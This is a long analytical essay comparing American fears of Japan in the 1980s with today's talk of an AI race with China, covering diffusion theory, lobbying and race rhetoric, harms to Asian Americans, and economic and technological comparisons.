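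The product count is the better measure, but it does not show that all was well. A surplus in computers and aircraft can hide the collapse of the American share of the memory chip market. Reich's point also applies here, because chips that Texas Instruments shipped home from Japan counted as Japanese exports. Congress could not have judged from any single balance whether the country was falling behind, because the answer differed by product.

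### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the alarmists had the wrong theory of how technology makes countries powerful. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) in an International Monetary Fund magazine, discusses the fear that Japan would win through consumer electronics and chips alongside today's contest over AI.

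The usual theory is that a country rises by dominating innovation in a new, fast-growing industry and collecting monopoly profits from it. In the doctoral thesis *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Ding (2021) calls this the leading-sector explanation and proposes another. It is based on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which nearly every industry can use. No country can easily keep all the important advances in such a technology to itself. The large productivity gains come later, as the technology spreads through the economy, a process called diffusion. In Ding's account, a country that spreads the technology more widely than its rivals grows faster for decades, and its economy eventually overtakes theirs.

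Jeffrey Ding argues that a broad supply of ordinary engineering skill makes technology spread faster. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), he says that schools and training systems that turn out many competent engineers fill vacancies across the economy and help the people who develop a technology and those who apply it share information. A country can lack this broad skill base even if it has the best inventors in the world.

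Ding's history covers three industrial revolutions, the third of which ran from about 1960 to the start of this century and gave Japan its chance to overtake the United States. He told The Wire China that Japan took a commanding share of the markets for consumer electronics and key chip components but fell far behind the United States in putting computers to use. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* attributes the difference to America's large pool of software engineers and computer scientists.

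The best evidence is Ding's sector-by-sector comparison of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Japan's productivity kept pace with America's in the industries that made information technology but lagged far behind in those that used it intensively. Most American commentators judged Japan by its chipmakers and electronics firms, so they saw an equal or a superior and missed the rest of the economy.

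The crash of 1990 and 1991 explains this pattern less well than it would explain a general slowdown, because a slump ought to hurt makers and users alike. But Japanese electronics firms sold much of their output abroad, so they depended less on demand at home than Japanese shops and banks did, and the slump may have hurt them less. Ding says only that diffusion explains "in part" why Japan's productivity growth stalled. Three industrial revolutions are also a small sample from which to draw a law about great powers.

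The alarm over television is a simpler case, because Japan led in a version of the technology that had no future. *'Japan Inc.' and Other Tales of Industrial Policy Apocalypse*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, notes that Japan had working high-definition sets by 1979. In 1988 Prestowitz lamented that there were "not even any Americans involved in this struggle". But the Japanese standard was analogue, and by 1994 Japan conceded that the digital format American developers favoured would prevail. The paper also cites a research institute of Japan's finance ministry, which in 2000 called the Japanese model "the cause of our failure". Japan was then a decade into a slump, so this was not a neutral time to judge the model.

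Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, argues in *How America outcompeted Japan* (2025) that forecasts of American decline failed because the United States excelled at the start of the computer age, rather than because Japan stumbled. By 1995, when the computer boom reached the productivity statistics, the United States had pulled decisively ahead. Frey credits open competition and the freedom of American firms to rearrange their global supply chains as technology changed.

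*How America Outcompeted Japan* also explains that Japan had looked so strong because its ministries were very good at absorbing other people's technology. A senior MITI official, Shigeru Sahashi, threatened to block IBM's business in Japan unless the company licensed its technology to local firms for a royalty of at most 5 per cent, and IBM agreed. Such pressure works only while foreign firms have technology worth licensing. By 1980 Japanese car workers were about 17 per cent more productive than American ones, and officials had fewer obvious models to copy.

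Frey's account leaves out the trade protection that American firms received. Washington won a chip agreement from Tokyo in 1986, put duties on Japanese electronics in 1987 and negotiated limits on imports of machine tools. Frey needs to show that American firms recovered despite these measures, or at least without much help from them. His case is strongest in software and personal computers, where protection did little, and weaker in chips. He and Ding agree on the outcome but would advise a government differently, since a country could have fierce competition and too few engineers, or plenty of engineers and little competition.

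In Ding's theory, the contest takes place in factories, offices and hospitals rather than laboratories, and China could still win it. He doubts that it will, because he thinks party direction works well for building high-speed railways but badly for spreading a general-purpose technology among small and medium-sized businesses. He also thinks the excitement over Chinese electric cars repeats the old mistake, because cars are one industry, while AI is changing many, including electric car manufacturing.

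AI might nonetheless break the pattern. Electricity did little to speed up research on electricity itself, so followers had decades to catch up. If AI speeds up AI research as much as Amodei expects, the country with the best models could gain a large military advantage before they had spread through any economy. Ding's three revolutions include no such case, so they are not evidence against it. His theory is a better guide if AI's effects come mainly through ordinary businesses.

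### Whether China is racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge makes a different charge, that Americans have mistaken China's goal. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he argues that Chinese strategy puts long-term development first and that the companies pursuing superintelligence are in Silicon Valley. He also co-wrote the 2018 paper that separated the dangers of race talk from those of an actual race.

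China's published policy supports Ding's argument well. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 called for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. It listed science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government among the places to deploy them. On Ding's theory these are sensible targets, if party officials can meet them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Neither AI Plus nor the 2017 plan has a comparable goal.

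The wording of Chinese policy is less clear than it looks in translation. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks, so people on both sides of the argument can quote it.

Chinese companies are much plainer about pursuing AGI. DeepSeek describes its mission as unravelling "the mystery of AGI with curiosity", and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's first aim, and that September he described superintelligence as the goal after AGI. Chinese laboratories also kept releasing frontier models, meaning models among the most capable at the time, in 2026.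 A firm can build such a model to sell a coding assistant, so the releases prove little about motive. But they show that a national policy of deployment has not stopped Chinese firms from building frontier models.

Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts the Chinese government's strategy with American companies' ambitions. The contrast is much weaker if we compare the same kind of actor in both countries. Leading companies in both say they want AGI. The governments differ more clearly, but partly in emphasis, since the White House also wants the world to adopt American AI.

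China's restraint may not be a choice. Liang said in the same interview that DeepSeek's problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips. A country short of computing power has good reason to stress applications, whatever it would do if it had more. DeepSeek published R1 for anyone to download, which makes sense for a follower that wants customers and goodwill but would be odd for a company with a decisive advantage.

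Whether Beijing itself wants AGI, or only Chinese companies do, matters for American policy. If only the companies want it, Beijing could restrain them as part of a deal without giving up a national goal. If Beijing wants it too and merely lacks the chips, an American slowdown would achieve less than Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading suggests. How Chinese laboratories use additional computing power would be better evidence than any mission statement, especially if the state pays for it and directs it to training larger models instead of serving users.

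## The case that race rhetoric serves the people who use it

Critics who think American alarmists misread Japan, and may be misreading China, give two explanations for why the alarm was so popular both times. Some say people warn of a foreign threat because the warning brings them subsidies, contracts, votes or lighter regulation. Others say Americans describe rivals as dangerous partly to describe themselves, which doesn't require anyone to profit or lie. Writers often combine these explanations, but they need different evidence. The first has to show who gained from the warning, and the second has to show why some rivals frighten Americans more than others that are just as strong.

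### The chip makers in Washington

In 1977 leaders of five American chip companies, including Robert Noyce of Intel and Jerry Sanders of Advanced Micro Devices, founded the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). They wanted tax relief for research, better patent protection for chip designs and more government attention to Japan. At first hardly anyone listened. In *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, the trade economist Douglas Irwin (1996) writes that President Carter's trade representative reportedly answered "so?" when chip executives told him that the Japanese were coming.

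The executives came back in the slump of 1981. They asked for an end to Japanese dumping and to the copying of new designs, and for an equal chance to sell in Japan. Most of Reagan's officials were unenthusiastic, partly because the industry was still making money. Clyde Prestowitz, then at the Commerce Department, was one of the few who took its side.

The Semiconductor Industry Association won support without spending much. Its Washington budget in the mid-1980s was about $1 million a year, and the chip companies' political committees gave candidates $354,318 in 1985–86, at the height of the dispute. Its great asset was the industry's executives. Robert Noyce, a co-inventor of the integrated circuit, was reportedly in Washington a fifth of the time in the early 1980s, and he got meetings that an association's staff rarely could.

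In 1983 the SIA published its main argument, *The Effect of Government Targeting on World Semiconductor Competition*. It blamed a decade or more of "coordinated effort by the Japanese government" for the rise of Japan's chip makers. The SIA alleged that Tokyo had given them between $507 million and $2 billion from 1976 to 1982, organised their research as a cartel and reserved the home market for them. Irwin thinks American trade law shaped this argument. Washington had so far used Section 301 only against foreign governments' conduct, so the SIA had no case if Hitachi and Toshiba had simply invested shrewdly. He judges Japan's formal support "modest at best". MITI's main chip programme cost $200 million over four years. A critic at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, called the SIA's report "highly polemical" but accepted that charges of subsidised dumping raised serious policy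 questions.

Companies wanted different policies toward Japan depending on their place in the chip business. Intel and National Semiconductor sold chips and gained from higher prices. IBM made chips for its own computers and bought many more. It opposed a dumping complaint soon after joining the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) in 1982, and the association never filed one. Texas Instruments, which had factories in Japan, was cautious too. Chip workers took almost no part, probably because their skills were in demand elsewhere in high technology.

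The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) was a lobby arguing for its members' profits, but it was right about the market. In late 1979 the International Trade Commission, a neutral federal agency, had concluded that American chip makers could keep their lead. Within seven years those companies had lost most of the world DRAM market.

The industry was much less reliable about the cause. In 1981 a representative of Hewlett-Packard, which bought memory chips from both American and Japanese producers, showed a conference that the Japanese chips had far fewer defects. American producers heatedly denied this but later had to admit it. The SIA also blamed Japanese policy for collapses in chip prices that had other causes. A chip costs little to make once the factory exists, so firms keep producing in a slump and prices plunge. That had already happened in 1974–75, before Japanese competition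 mattered.

### Promises and threats in AI research

The historian Colin Garvey argues in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018) that some AI researchers used Japan in a similar way. He begins with the promises researchers had made earlier. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell published a prediction that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, funded them and other AI pioneers lavishly, then cut the money in the early 1970s when no such machine existed. The roboticist Hans Moravec remembered colleagues who felt they could not promise less in a new proposal than in the last one, "so they promised more".

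Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, needed another argument, and in Garvey's account he found it in the Fifth Generation project. He could warn that Japan would make AI work, rather than promise that AI would work. In an invited speech in Tokyo in October 1981, he praised the project and called for more international collaboration. As soon as he got home, he began touring American computer science departments at his own expense to raise the alarm about it. In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned that the United States could become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society" and called for a national programme like the space shuttle. Western governments soon funded several large computing programmes. At a conference on the American programme, a participant said it was already a success because "We've got the money".

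In a critical 1983 review of the book, the AI scientist Joseph Weizenbaum observed that, according to America's own AI leaders, Japan's goals had nearly been achieved 25 years earlier.

Garvey is more convincing about the effect of Feigenbaum's warning than about Feigenbaum's sincerity. Garvey's best evidence of motive is that Feigenbaum praised the project in Tokyo and warned about it at home almost at once. But someone who believed that his kind of AI would transform the economy might well admire Japan for adopting it and fear the result. Feigenbaum had a financial stake in the field, since he had co-founded two companies to sell such software, but he also paid his own fares.

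He doesn't automatically extend the charge to China. In 2018 he thought the Chinese threat "may have some substance" because of China's 2017 plan, which he described as aiming at world domination in AI by 2030. The plan's own wording is weaker.

### How the China story reached Washington

The fullest argument that companies have promoted the idea of a race with China is *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu drew on it for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer, an AI policy publication that Hashim edits. Liu follows the story from 2017 through advertisements, testimony, essays, lobbying campaigns and submissions to government, and compares these with the contracts, donations and job moves of the people involved.

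| Date | Who | Claim about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | Restrictions on facial recognition would put Americans behind Chinese firms | Freedom to develop it |
| 2021 | National Security Commission on AI, under Eric Schmidt | China's plans and progress should concern all Americans | Five times the Pentagon's AI spending, more research money, tighter controls on chipmaking machines |
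| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | A Californian AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
| January 2025 | Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | America risked losing an "AI War" | A five-point plan to win it |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Chinese AI would be authoritarian | Faster building of data centres, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules for training data |
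| 2025 | Nvidia | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser export controls |

Altman's claim was the easiest to check. According to the New Yorker, which Liu cites, one American official who dealt with him concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's 2025 submission mentions China more than thirty times, including in every proposal. Copyright does affect competition with China, since a company allowed to train on more books may build a better model, but almost any cost to an AI company could be linked to China in the same way.

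Two defence contractors that warned about China won large contracts. Scale AI won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's annual request for AI rose from roughly $800 million to $1.8 billion between 2021 and 2024. Companies spent a record $130 million on AI lobbying in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI Policy* (2026). *AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls the arms race story a "critical asset" for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage. None of this shows that the warnings led to the contracts, since a Pentagon worried about China would have bought AI anyway.

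Liu's more telling evidence is that companies that agree there is a race want to win it in ways that suit their own businesses. Nvidia sells chips and calls export controls misguided. Anthropic, which sells no chips and competes with Chinese model makers, wants the controls tightened. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all need electricity, and all three pressed for more energy infrastructure in their submissions for the AI Action Plan, according to Just Security, an online forum on national security law. The Biden administration used the race to justify withholding technology, while the Trump administration used it to justify deregulation and selling American AI abroad.

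In 2005, between the two periods of alarm, the Los Angeles Times' *Familiar Trade Fears, but Bigger Risks* noted that the carmakers and chip firms that had pushed hardest for action against Japan now depended on China for sales and imports. Smaller manufacturers that produced mainly at home led the campaign against China instead.

Critics on both political sides say that race rhetoric is self-interested. *Big AI subsidizes the Left — then begs Trump for protection*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, attacked OpenAI and Anthropic from the right for raising the alarm about cheaper Chinese models. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in an essay quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, argues that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies. If so, these companies can cite China as a patriotic reason for competing with one another, which they would do anyway.

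Liu's history has gaps. She dates American fears of losing an AI race to China's plan of July 2017, but Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz opened a hearing in the autumn of 2016 by warning against ceding AI leadership to China and Russia. At least one powerful politician was therefore voicing this fear before most of the lobbying she describes. By the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, the fear was widely shared. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism" as one of the hearings' themes and quotes the head of a small AI firm cautioning senators against adopting China's regulations. Liu also offers examples rather than counts, so her article cannot show how often the companies lobbied without mentioning China, or how often they changed an official's mind.

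### Telling motive from truth

People with a motive for making a claim may still be right, as the SIA was in its warning about DRAMs. The sceptics have had motives too, so dismissing everyone with a stake would exclude almost everyone in both debates. Japanese chip firms and their association spent $3.8 million on the trade dispute in the United States between 1985 and 1987, roughly as much as the SIA did. Nvidia profits if Washington worries less about China. Irwin worked for President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986 and 1987, when the chip agreement with Japan was new.

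One way to test a warning is to find people who know the facts and have no reason to exaggerate them. Hewlett-Packard was in that position in 1981, because a chip buyer loses money by misjudging whose chips fail. For AI, a Commerce Department analysis that Axios reported in 2026 put DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. The department belongs to an administration that wants to win the race, but it was not raising money or selling models. An eight-month gap gives little support to either the claim that there is no rival or the claim that China has already caught up.

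Judging whether speakers are sincere requires different evidence. One test is whether they say the same thing in private. Axios reported in January 2025 that President Biden's senior officials always returned to the subject of China in background conversations and spoke more bluntly than in public. This is evidence against the idea that they were only repeating an official line, though officials also have a purpose when they talk to reporters. Another test is whether speakers ever recommend something that costs them money. Liu meets this test, because she names Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), Transformer's main funder, among those who shaped the Biden policy she criticises.

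The timing of alarm can also help show whether it is self-interested, but only where the speaker's troubles and the rival's progress come at different times. Irwin found that chip makers demanded trade relief mostly during slumps and lost interest when demand returned. This pattern fits self-interest, but it also fits honest alarm, because the Japanese firms kept investing through the slumps and won most of their new customers then.

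Sincere and self-interested people may also use the same rhetoric. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications along with policy documents, and found that even some critics of the rhetoric think its users partly believe it. They also describe scholarship arguing that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public.

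### Danger and national identity

The political scientist David Campbell gave the classic version of the argument from identity in *Writing Security* (1992), a study of American foreign policy. "Danger is not an objective condition," he wrote, meaning that the facts do not settle which hazards people will treat as threats to the nation. The American government declared war on illegal drugs, for example, though tobacco and alcohol kill far more Americans. Campbell argued that when officials name what is foreign and dangerous, they also say what the country is. By describing the enemy as regimented and dishonest, they present their own country as free and law-abiding. A state that ended every danger would lose one of its main ways of describing itself. So when the Soviet Union collapsed, he expected Americans to find other dangers, and Japan was an obvious candidate.

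Recent research on technology policy makes similar arguments. Ducci and Lee, of the universities of Bologna and Kent, attribute the American side of the "tech war" with China to a change in the dominant story about China. They contrast this with the realist view that China's growth would have provoked the same reaction whatever the story. A summary published by the British International Studies Association describes an American narrative of AI in which the United States is a challenged leader, China the main threat and Europe a friendly but difficult partner.

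The idea of "techno-Orientalism" builds on the critic Edward Said's *Orientalism* (1978), which argued that Europeans defined themselves as rational and modern by picturing the East as backward. This picture did not fit Japan in the 1980s, which seemed more modern than the West. David Morley and Kevin Robins, two British media scholars, argued in *Spaces of Identity* (1995) that Westerners adapted the contrast by imagining the Japanese as cold, robotic and inhumanly efficient, and themselves as creative and feeling.

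Kerry McInerney, a Cambridge researcher, applies this to AI in *Yellow Techno-Peril*. She argues that arms race rhetoric presents China as a threat from an alien civilisation and revives old prejudices about Asians. According to He and Heeks, she also draws parallels with the treatment of Japan in the 1980s and the anti-Asian violence of those years. Most other critics of the rhetoric have worried about war and AI safety, and tend to miss this harm.

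The idea that identity shapes fear is hard to test, because almost any alarm can be described as a nation defining itself. The best test is to compare reactions to different foreigners who did the same thing. Throughout the 1980s British companies owned more American businesses than Japanese companies did, yet no British equivalent of *Rising Sun* became a bestseller. This is good evidence that something besides the size of the holdings mattered, but it isn't decisive, because Japanese holdings were growing faster and Americans could buy companies in Britain much more easily than in Japan.

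The comparison is harder with China because no other country has the same combination of size, government and armed forces. Ducci and Lee can point out that American policy stayed friendly through decades of Chinese growth and then changed quickly. A realist can answer that countries don't worry about a rival until it is big enough to matter. Campbell's approach also doesn't settle how large a danger is, because a rival can help Americans define themselves and still be dangerous, as the Soviet Union was with its thousands of nuclear warheads.

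### Changing the names

In May 2026 Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, tested how similar the two alarms are by taking a warning that the columnist Jack Anderson wrote about Japan in 1988 and changing only the names. *What the 1980s 'Japan Panic' Tells Us About Today's 'China Threat'* (2026) opens with the altered version, which says that China is a nation of engineers and producers while America is a nation of lawyers and consumers, and that the Chinese seem bent on "the economic conquest of America".

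The passage reads as current. Dan Wang's book *Breakneck* (2025) contrasts China's "engineering state" with America's "lawyerly society". Daum also cites other rhetoric from the 1980s, such as Walter Mondale's fear that American children would be left to "sweep up around Japanese computers".

But the swap test works best on writing that contains little information. Anderson admitted that he could not prove his claim, and offered a whispered word and "knowing looks" as evidence. A passage about national character and suspicion will fit any strong exporter. The swap fails with more specific claims. It would have made little sense in 1988 to call Japan a military rival, as Nadia Schadlow called China, because American troops were stationed in Japan to defend it. A sentence about Japan's share of the DRAM market in 1986 would not be true of China.

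Similar wording shows that writers are reusing familiar language, and it gives readers a reason to discount the parts of a warning that would fit either country. It cannot show that the two threats are equally unreal, because people raise real and false alarms in the same words. Daum notes the huge differences between Japan and China.

### Harm to people

Talk of a national threat, whether or not it is true, can harm people who merely look as if they belong to the other side. On 19 June 1982 Vincent Chin, a 27-year-old Chinese American, got into a fight at a Detroit-area club with Ronald Ebens, a supervisor at Chrysler, and Ebens's stepson Michael Nitz, who had lost his job in the car industry. A dancer later testified that Ebens had blamed people like Chin for putting Americans out of work. The two men chased Chin through the streets, and Ebens beat him with a baseball bat. Chin died four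 days later. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 2005 that his killers had thought he was Japanese.

Ebens and Nitz admitted manslaughter, and in 1983 a judge gave them probation and fines of $3,000 each. After protests by Asian Americans, federal prosecutors charged both with violating Chin's civil rights. A jury convicted Ebens in 1984, but an appeals court overturned the verdict, and a new jury acquitted him in 1987. He always denied that Chin's ancestry motivated the attack.

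The killing is better evidence of resentment over cars than of any effect of race rhetoric, because it came before the SIA's report, Feigenbaum's book and most of the alarm about chips. But the victim was a Chinese American killed out of anger at Japan, which supports Morley, Robins and McInerney's point that the hostility was not aimed very precisely at one country.

The harm in the China case came partly from the government. In February 2018 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, described China as a "whole-of-society threat". That November the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to prosecute economic spying and the theft of trade secrets. Over time it brought more cases against academics for not disclosing Chinese jobs or grants. In late 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic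 Espionage Act, and nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, which understates the prosecutors' record because some cases were still open and many defendants were in China, out of reach.

Prosecutors had the least success in their cases against academics. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. One exception was Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist without Chinese ancestry, whom a jury found guilty of lying about his Chinese funding. In research cited by He and Heeks, Chinese American scientists described fear and anxiety that led them to consider leaving the country or giving up federal grants. If many did, the initiative drove away some of the people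 the United States needed to stay ahead in AI.

The department dropped the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who oversaw its national security cases, said he had found no evidence of bias in the prosecutions, but that grouping them under China's name had created a "harmful perception" that the department treated people with ties to China differently. Some of the spying was real. In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation. Prosecutors could have brought that case without an initiative named after a country.

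## How far China resembles the Japan of the 1980s

Jeremy Daum could easily substitute China for Japan in an old warning, but the two countries differ in size, technology and, above all, relations with the United States. People who use Japan's example to predict how the contest with China will end assume that these differences matter little.

### Size

At their closest, Japan's and China's economies were each about three-quarters the size of America's at market exchange rates. Japan reached that level in 1995 (Taipei Times, 2024), and China reached 77 per cent in 2021 (International Business Times). China had fallen back to 65 per cent by 2025, according to Lau's Hong Kong lecture *China in the Global Economy* (2026). An article in China Leadership Monitor compares shares of world output and finds an even closer match. On these numbers, China looks like Japan did about a generation earlier,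 at the start of its relative decline.

| Measure | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|
| Output relative to the US, market exchange rates | 60% (1988), about 75% (1995) | 77% (2021), 65% (2025) |
| Output relative to the US, purchasing power | about 40% (1990) | 130% (2024) |
| Population relative to the US | about half | about four times |
| Share of world output, market exchange rates | 18% (1994), 4% (2023) | 18.3% (2021), 16.9% (2023) |
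| Share of world manufacturing | 21.5% (1995) | 28% (2023) |

The difference in population makes the comparison misleading. Japan had half as many people as the United States, so it could match American output only if its output per head were twice the American level. China needs only about a quarter of the American level. By Lau's figures, China's output per head in 2025 was $14,197, about 16 per cent of the American figure of $89,962. The Chinese could therefore remain far poorer than the Japanese were in the 1980s and still have the world's largest economy.

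Lau estimates that China's economy drew level with America's in 2014 when measured by purchasing power, which values goods at the same prices in both countries. Japan's economy never came close by this measure. Its output per head was 17 per cent below the American level in 1990, according to Brink News' *No, China Is Not The 'Next Japan'*. That must be a purchasing-power figure, because at market exchange rates Japan's output per head was already higher than America's. Since Japan had half as many people, its whole economy was about two-fifths the size of America's.

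CSIS's *Unpacking China's GDP* recommends market exchange rates for comparing countries' weight in the world and purchasing power parity for activity inside a country. The Chinese government pays its soldiers, engineers and shipyards in renminbi, so purchasing power is the better guide to the army or research programme it can afford, except for what it buys abroad, such as chipmaking machines, where market rates are better. CSIS also warns that Chinese officials have often padded economic data, so all the Chinese figures may be somewhat too high.

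Exchange rates also made Japan's economy look larger. The yen rose steeply after 1985, so the same factories' output was worth more in dollars. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Manufacturing in International Perspective* (2017) puts the peak of Japan's share of world manufacturing in 1995, when the yen was close to a record high. A later edition reports that when the yen lost 40 per cent against the dollar between 2012 and 2015, Japan's manufacturing, measured in dollars, shrank by 27 per cent. China, by contrast, has generally kept the renminbi weak, which makes its economy look smaller.

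Some Americans feared that Japan, and later China, would out-manufacture the United States. Japan never did, but China overtook the United States as the largest manufacturing country in 2010. By 2023 China's factories produced more than those of the United States, Japan and Germany together, according to CSIS's *Measuring China's Manufacturing Might*.

The two economies are most alike in how they grew and then slowed. *Will China's economy follow the same path as Japan's?* (2025), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, finds very high saving and low household spending in both. Both had a property bubble, which burst in the early 1990s in Japan and in 2021 in China, and both governments responded by backing further growth in manufacturing. *What happened to Japan?* (2023), a syndicated column in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, points out that most of China's economy is further behind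 best practice abroad than Japan's was in 1990. China therefore has more room to grow by catching up, but it may not do so. The Bruegel brief cites evidence that China's productivity growth has been falling along with its output growth.

### Technology

American alarm about memory chips in the 1980s concerned a market that Japan had already won, whereas alarm about AI concerns a lead that the United States still holds. CSIS ranks Chinese firms as world leaders in electric cars and lithium-ion batteries, on both innovation and price, but finds them well behind in chips and aircraft. China still imports critical chipmaking machines, and its first large home-built airliner, the C919, relies heavily on foreign parts. Japan in the 1980s, by contrast, was strong in chips, the industry that the Pentagon's advisers thought most important.

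Bruegel's economists think China is closer to the technological frontier than Japan was at a comparable stage. Their judgement is compatible with the newspaper column's because theirs concerns China's best firms and laboratories, while the column's concerns the average Chinese business. Measures of research are also mixed. Lau reports that in 2020 Chinese scientists overtook Americans in the number of papers among the most-cited 1 per cent. China remains well behind the United States, Japan and the EU in patents granted in the United States. Chinese inventors take out most of their patents at home, so the American count probably understates their work, and the Chinese count, which they lead, probably overstates it.

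Direct estimates of the gap in AI mostly cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, compared scores on a set of standard tests and put the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a wider gap in cybersecurity. The Commerce Department estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind. These estimates cover different models, skills and dates, so they don't show that the gap shrank from eight months to three during 2026.

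A gap in months measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, so if models improve twice as fast, a three-month gap covers twice as much improvement. The estimates also leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap between the best American and Chinese laboratories could be larger than the gap between their products. A follower that learns from the leader's published work, or trains on the output of its models, may stay three months behind for years without being able to take the lead.

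Test scores also don't measure how much a country can do with a model. A country with few advanced chips might have a model nearly as good as the best but be able to run far fewer copies of it. This matters if AI's power comes from large numbers of agents working at once, and Anthropic sees computing power as the democracies' main lead. On Jeffrey Ding's theory, the number of factories and hospitals using AI would matter more than model quality or computing power. So although a three-month gap is good evidence that Chinese developers are competent, it is poor evidence of which country will gain more from AI.

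### An ally and an adversary

Japan was a treaty ally with American bases on its soil. Dirickson describes its defence as dependent on the United States and notes that its constitution prohibited war. Even so, by one account he cites, Japan had the third-largest military budget in the world in the 1980s, while spending only about 1 per cent of its output on defence. Washington wanted Japan to do more for its own defence, so each improvement in Japan's forces reduced tension, whereas the United States has responded to improvements in China's forces by arming against them.

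China has nuclear weapons and claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy. It has vowed to bring the island under its control, by force if necessary (Johnson and Yoshida 2026, *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations*, Japan Times). Nothing in the Japan case corresponds to this, though a few writers did foresee a war with Japan. *The Coming War with Japan* (1991), by George Friedman and Meredith Lebard, argued that Japan's need for imported raw materials would lead it to rearm and contest American control of the seas. Dirickson calls the book alarmist in hindsight. He also finds that attacks on Japan's political system never played a significant part in the rivalry, while China's turn towards harsher authoritarian rule has become a large part of the present one.

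Security also came into the quarrel with Japan, but the enemy was the Soviet Union. In 1987 Americans learned that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviets milling machines, allegedly for making quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio-cassette player with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Nair's *Huawei To Hell* treats the American campaign against Huawei as a sequel to this episode. It reports that a senior Pentagon official, Richard Armitage, admitted within a year that the Soviets had had quiet propellers three years before Toshiba sold them anything.

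The Toshiba episode is a good reason to ask for evidence when politicians accuse a foreign company. *Competing With China on Technology and Innovation* (Schoff and Ito, 2019) noted that the public had seen little concrete evidence of hidden access in Huawei's equipment. But Toshiba's critics said that it had broken its own side's rules, whereas Huawei's critics fear that the Chinese government could order the company to spy. The same study notes that a 2017 Chinese law obliges firms to support the state's intelligence work.

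### What pressure could obtain

The alliance gave Washington unusual influence over Tokyo. In September 1985 the finance ministers and central bankers of the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain agreed at the Plaza Hotel in New York to weaken the dollar, and the yen then rose steeply. Japan also agreed to "voluntary" limits on some exports and signed the chip agreement of 1986. Bruegel's economists judge that the trade talks of the period heavily favoured American interests. Dependence on American troops probably made it harder for Japan to refuse, but it doesn't explain everything, because France was less dependent and also joined the Plaza agreement.

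China has so far avoided any such deal on its currency, and it can retaliate. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of certain rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many weapons. In October it greatly widened the controls, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused the new measures for a year, and in November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January. The licensing of seven rare earths that began in April 2025 never stopped, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

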